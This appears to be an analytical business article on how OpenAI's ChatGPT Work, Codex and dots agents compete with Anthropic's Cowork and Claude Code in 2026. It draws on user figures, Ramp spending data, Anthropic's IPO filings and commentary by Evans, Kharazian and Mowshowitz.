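In February, the last month with figures for both total and paying users, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026), another summary of the same announcement, adds 9 million paying business users, for a total of roughly one paying user for every 15 weekly users. The paying share is probably higher for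 Work, since its web and phone versions require a paid plan.

The figure of 2.5 million businesses is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025), which announced the first million in November 2025, counted every organisation that paid for a business version of ChatGPT or for OpenAI's models through the developer platform. If the definition hasn't changed, the number more than doubled in under eleven months. But a firm with two seats counts as much as a bank with thousands, and a software company that only buys API access may have no employees using Work.

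OpenAI has published more detail about Codex users before the launch. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that knowledge workers made up about 20% of users in June and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed Codex usage in the first half of the year and found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used skills. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

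Johnston and colleagues found that almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. The quantity of text is a poor measure of legal work, though, because much of it may go unused. All six authors worked for OpenAI, some as contractors. Use outside OpenAI was lower and more uneven, so its own staff are not a good guide to what other offices will do.

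### What OpenAI launched next

OpenAI announced a programme for small businesses on the same day as the 10 million figure. According to *OpenAI launches small business program* (Hall, 2026), the programme offered online training, in-person academies in the United States, beginner guides, and agents and partners chosen for small firms. Two days later, *OpenAI's latest service wants to get your company build* (Hale, 2026) covered OpenAI Presence, a service meant to help companies build AI agents and integrate them into their business.

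OpenAI moved Work to GPT-6 in September and added GPT-6.2 in November. According to OpenAI, new Work conversations that would have defaulted to Astra or Sol switched to GPT-6.2 automatically, while existing ones might show an optional prompt. Ordinary Chat kept its older models.

That difference is one sign that OpenAI had not yet merged Chat and Work. Brockman had confirmed that it would do so by the end of 2026, but at the end of November OpenAI's help page still described them as separate modes. Users of the newer phone app could switch between them from the model menu, but the two modes still had different models and usage limits.

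Shlok expects Work's design to become the default for ChatGPT's billion weekly users when the merger happens. The merger would also make the user figures even harder to interpret. If an ordinary question can start the agent, OpenAI could count people who never chose Work as users of it.

### How dots differ from ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's main announcement at DevDay was dots, its always-on personal agents. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes them as agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". They run on GPT-6 Astra, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). In that article's example, the user is preparing a launch when a competitor releases a rival product after working hours. The user phones the dot, which reworks the positioning and launch materials, and a new launch plan is ready the next day.

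Dots, Work and Codex all use the same harness, which OpenAI made open source that day, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Dots and Work differ mainly in how much the user has to specify. With Work, the manager asks for the October report and gets a file. If she instead made a dot responsible for keeping the department within budget, it would have to decide which invoices to look at and when to warn her. Work's scheduled tasks fall between the two, because they run without her but follow an instruction she wrote in advance.

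OpenAI also announced specialist dots for jobs such as accounting, marketing and law. A company sets these up centrally for its staff, and they overlap with Work more than a personal assistant does. A finance department might soon have to choose between asking Work for a reconciliation and having an accounting dot do it every month.

Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, and that dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. It is too early to know how many people will trust dots to do this.

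OpenAI was not first with this kind of agent either. 爱范儿 compared dots to Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and to Meta's Muse, whose appearance users can also customise. Palazzolo was blunter about the whole event, titling a newsletter *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*.

### Anthropic after July

董 reported that Anthropic first responded to the surge by extending its promotional offer on Fable 5 and raising the weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%, within hours of OpenAI reaching 7 million users.

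Anthropic then released new models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September, a few days before DevDay, and Fable 5.2 by November. Because Cowork depends on Claude models, a new model can change how well Cowork works even if the app looks the same.

Much more is known about Anthropic's finances than about Cowork's users, because on 26 October the company filed a prospectus for its share sale, and on 2 November it added third-quarter results. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) gives the revenue figures, from which first-quarter revenue can be calculated by subtraction. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business.

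| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | | About 145% | About 47% |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$974 million | −$567 million |

Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter when ChatGPT Work came out (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but it was still extraordinary for a company of its size. Its $567 million operating loss that quarter came largely from about $5 billion of short-term computing costs (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

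According to the prospectus, five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and nearly half came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, along with Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies.

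None of these numbers covers Cowork alone. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* attributes Anthropic's growth in 2026 largely to Claude Code, so Anthropic could gain many office users, or lose many to ChatGPT Work, without much effect on its total revenue.

Despite the slower quarter, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November, above the expected range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, likely in 2027, so its accounts are not yet public. In September it was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, according to Palazzolo.

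### Which company do businesses pay?

The best independent evidence comes from Ramp, a US corporate card and expense software company that can see what its customers buy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as using AI if it paid for an AI product that month, even if it bought only a single $20 subscription.

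| Share of Ramp's businesses paying | May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | Nearly 44% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39% | Nearly 40% | 40.6% |

The May and July figures appear in InternetUA's *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (2026). Its headline, which means "OpenAI is getting ahead of Anthropic among business users", is wrong because Anthropic took the lead in May and still had it in October. OpenAI was growing faster in the third quarter, according to Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian. Kitson's headline, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026), is more accurate.

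*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. Ramp declined in August to release the amounts behind its percentages, so OpenAI's faster growth doesn't show whether it sells more than Anthropic.

The percentages in the table aren't market shares either, because a business can pay both companies. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. The percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of Ramp's businesses (85.4 − 56.8), or half of those that paid for any AI, must have paid both.

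Ramp's sample overrepresents technology companies, because its card is popular in Silicon Valley, and misses many large companies that manage expenses through other providers. It also covers only the United States. Purchases through cloud marketplaces may show up as payments to Amazon or Microsoft, which would hide some of Anthropic's sales in particular. Surveys get very different results. According to Benaich, nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. That survey included many more people from large organisations.

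### Is the money going to office work?

So far, little AI spending comes from the people for whom OpenAI and Anthropic built their office agents. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, but Kharazian thinks this may reflect chatbots that answer customers. Finance, marketing, sales, legal and all other departments made up the remaining share, about 15%.

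Spending is also very concentrated, and 1% of the businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. A typical company in that 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, while the median business spends $16.32, less than the price of one Plus subscription.

Evans offers a possible reason in the newsletter where he criticised OpenAI's app. He argues that much office software solves problems its users didn't know they had, and that most people aren't inclined to build their own tools. He was writing about AI tools in general, but the point also applies to Work, which needs someone to describe a job before it can start. The manager has to recognise that Work could do her monthly report before she can ask for it.

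There is little sign yet that agents are doing much unattended work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' use of AI tokens stays level during the working week and drops sharply at the weekend, just like their ordinary card spending. If agents were working around the clock, usage would be more even. This doesn't rule out long tasks that someone starts on a weekday morning and leaves running until the afternoon, which is the main use OpenAI advertises for Work.

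### Did ChatGPT Work change the competition?

Adoption figures don't clearly show that ChatGPT Work has changed the competition with Anthropic. Anthropic led OpenAI by about 2 percentage points in May, about 4 in July and 4.2 in October. Both companies' shares rose after the launch.

OpenAI did gain on spending, but it isn't clear that Work was the reason. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day as Work, and developers could use the new models in Codex without opening Work. OpenAI then temporarily removed usage limits and cut its prices. In August, Kharazian credited the GPT-5.6 Sol model, which he said developers increasingly preferred. He also said Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and data retention rules.

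Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a similar explanation for Anthropic's weaker quarter. He cites users' dislike of several Opus models, the retention rules on Fable, the strength of GPT-6 Astra, and the claim that business is slower in summer. He does not list ChatGPT Work as a cause. Both he and Kharazian are interpreting events after the fact, but their explanations show that there could be many causes other than ChatGPT Work.

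A better test would compare companies that switched Work on with similar ones that had the same OpenAI models but left Work off. Suppose spending on OpenAI rose 10% in the first group and 8% in the second. Only the 2-percentage-point difference could be due to Work, and perhaps not all of it, because companies that adopt a new agent quickly may have been planning to spend more anyway. OpenAI has the data for this comparison. Outsiders would also learn something if it published separate user numbers for Work and Codex.

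### Can either company keep a lead?

Evans doesn't think Work has changed the competition. He wrote three days after the launch that the leading AI companies overtake each other every month or two, and that none has a lasting lead or a clear way to get one. As an example, he said Anthropic had attracted attention with Cowork, its office agent, and OpenAI now had Work, which did much the same. He said even SpaceXAI and Meta, which had fallen behind in 2025, were close again. He couldn't see what would keep competitors out except the cost.

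Events since July mostly support him. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. Switching can also be easy. On the way to DevDay, Willison planned to build a small tool with OpenAI's Codex Cloud, ran into problems and used Claude Code instead (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*). A company with hundreds of employees, approved plugins and saved skills would take longer to switch, but many companies already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

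The best case that Anthropic has a lasting advantage rests more on its customers than on its models. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated in June that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. It also put Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140% or more, which means that customers who spent $100 one year would together spend at least $140 the next, even after subtracting those who left. At a rate of 140%, the same group would spend $274 after three years, so Anthropic would grow quickly even without new customers.

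The Ramp figures give this argument some support. Anthropic's share of paying businesses stayed around 44% through a quarter when, by Mowshowitz's account, its models were relatively weak. If customers just followed the best model, more of them should have left. But PitchBook made its estimate before Anthropic published its accounts and during a boom when nearly everyone was buying more AI. It also warned that it would lower its rating if retention turned out to be below 120% excluding Google and Amazon, which are both customers and investors.

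A lead in models could also last if AI becomes good enough to speed up the development of its successors, because the first company to reach that point might improve too fast for others to catch up. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic doesn't have this advantage yet, and OpenAI could get there first.

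OpenAI's best advantage is its audience. Once Chat and Work merge, it can offer an office agent to 1.2 billion weekly users without persuading them to install anything new. But according to the February figures, most of those users had not paid for ChatGPT, and a company still has to approve the agent before its staff can use it with confidential files.

The cost that Evans mentioned is itself a barrier. According to AdValorem, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, although it could cancel some of the agreements. It expects to pay $69.8 billion of that in the twelve months from the end of September, more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The November share sale would raise about $68.5 billion.
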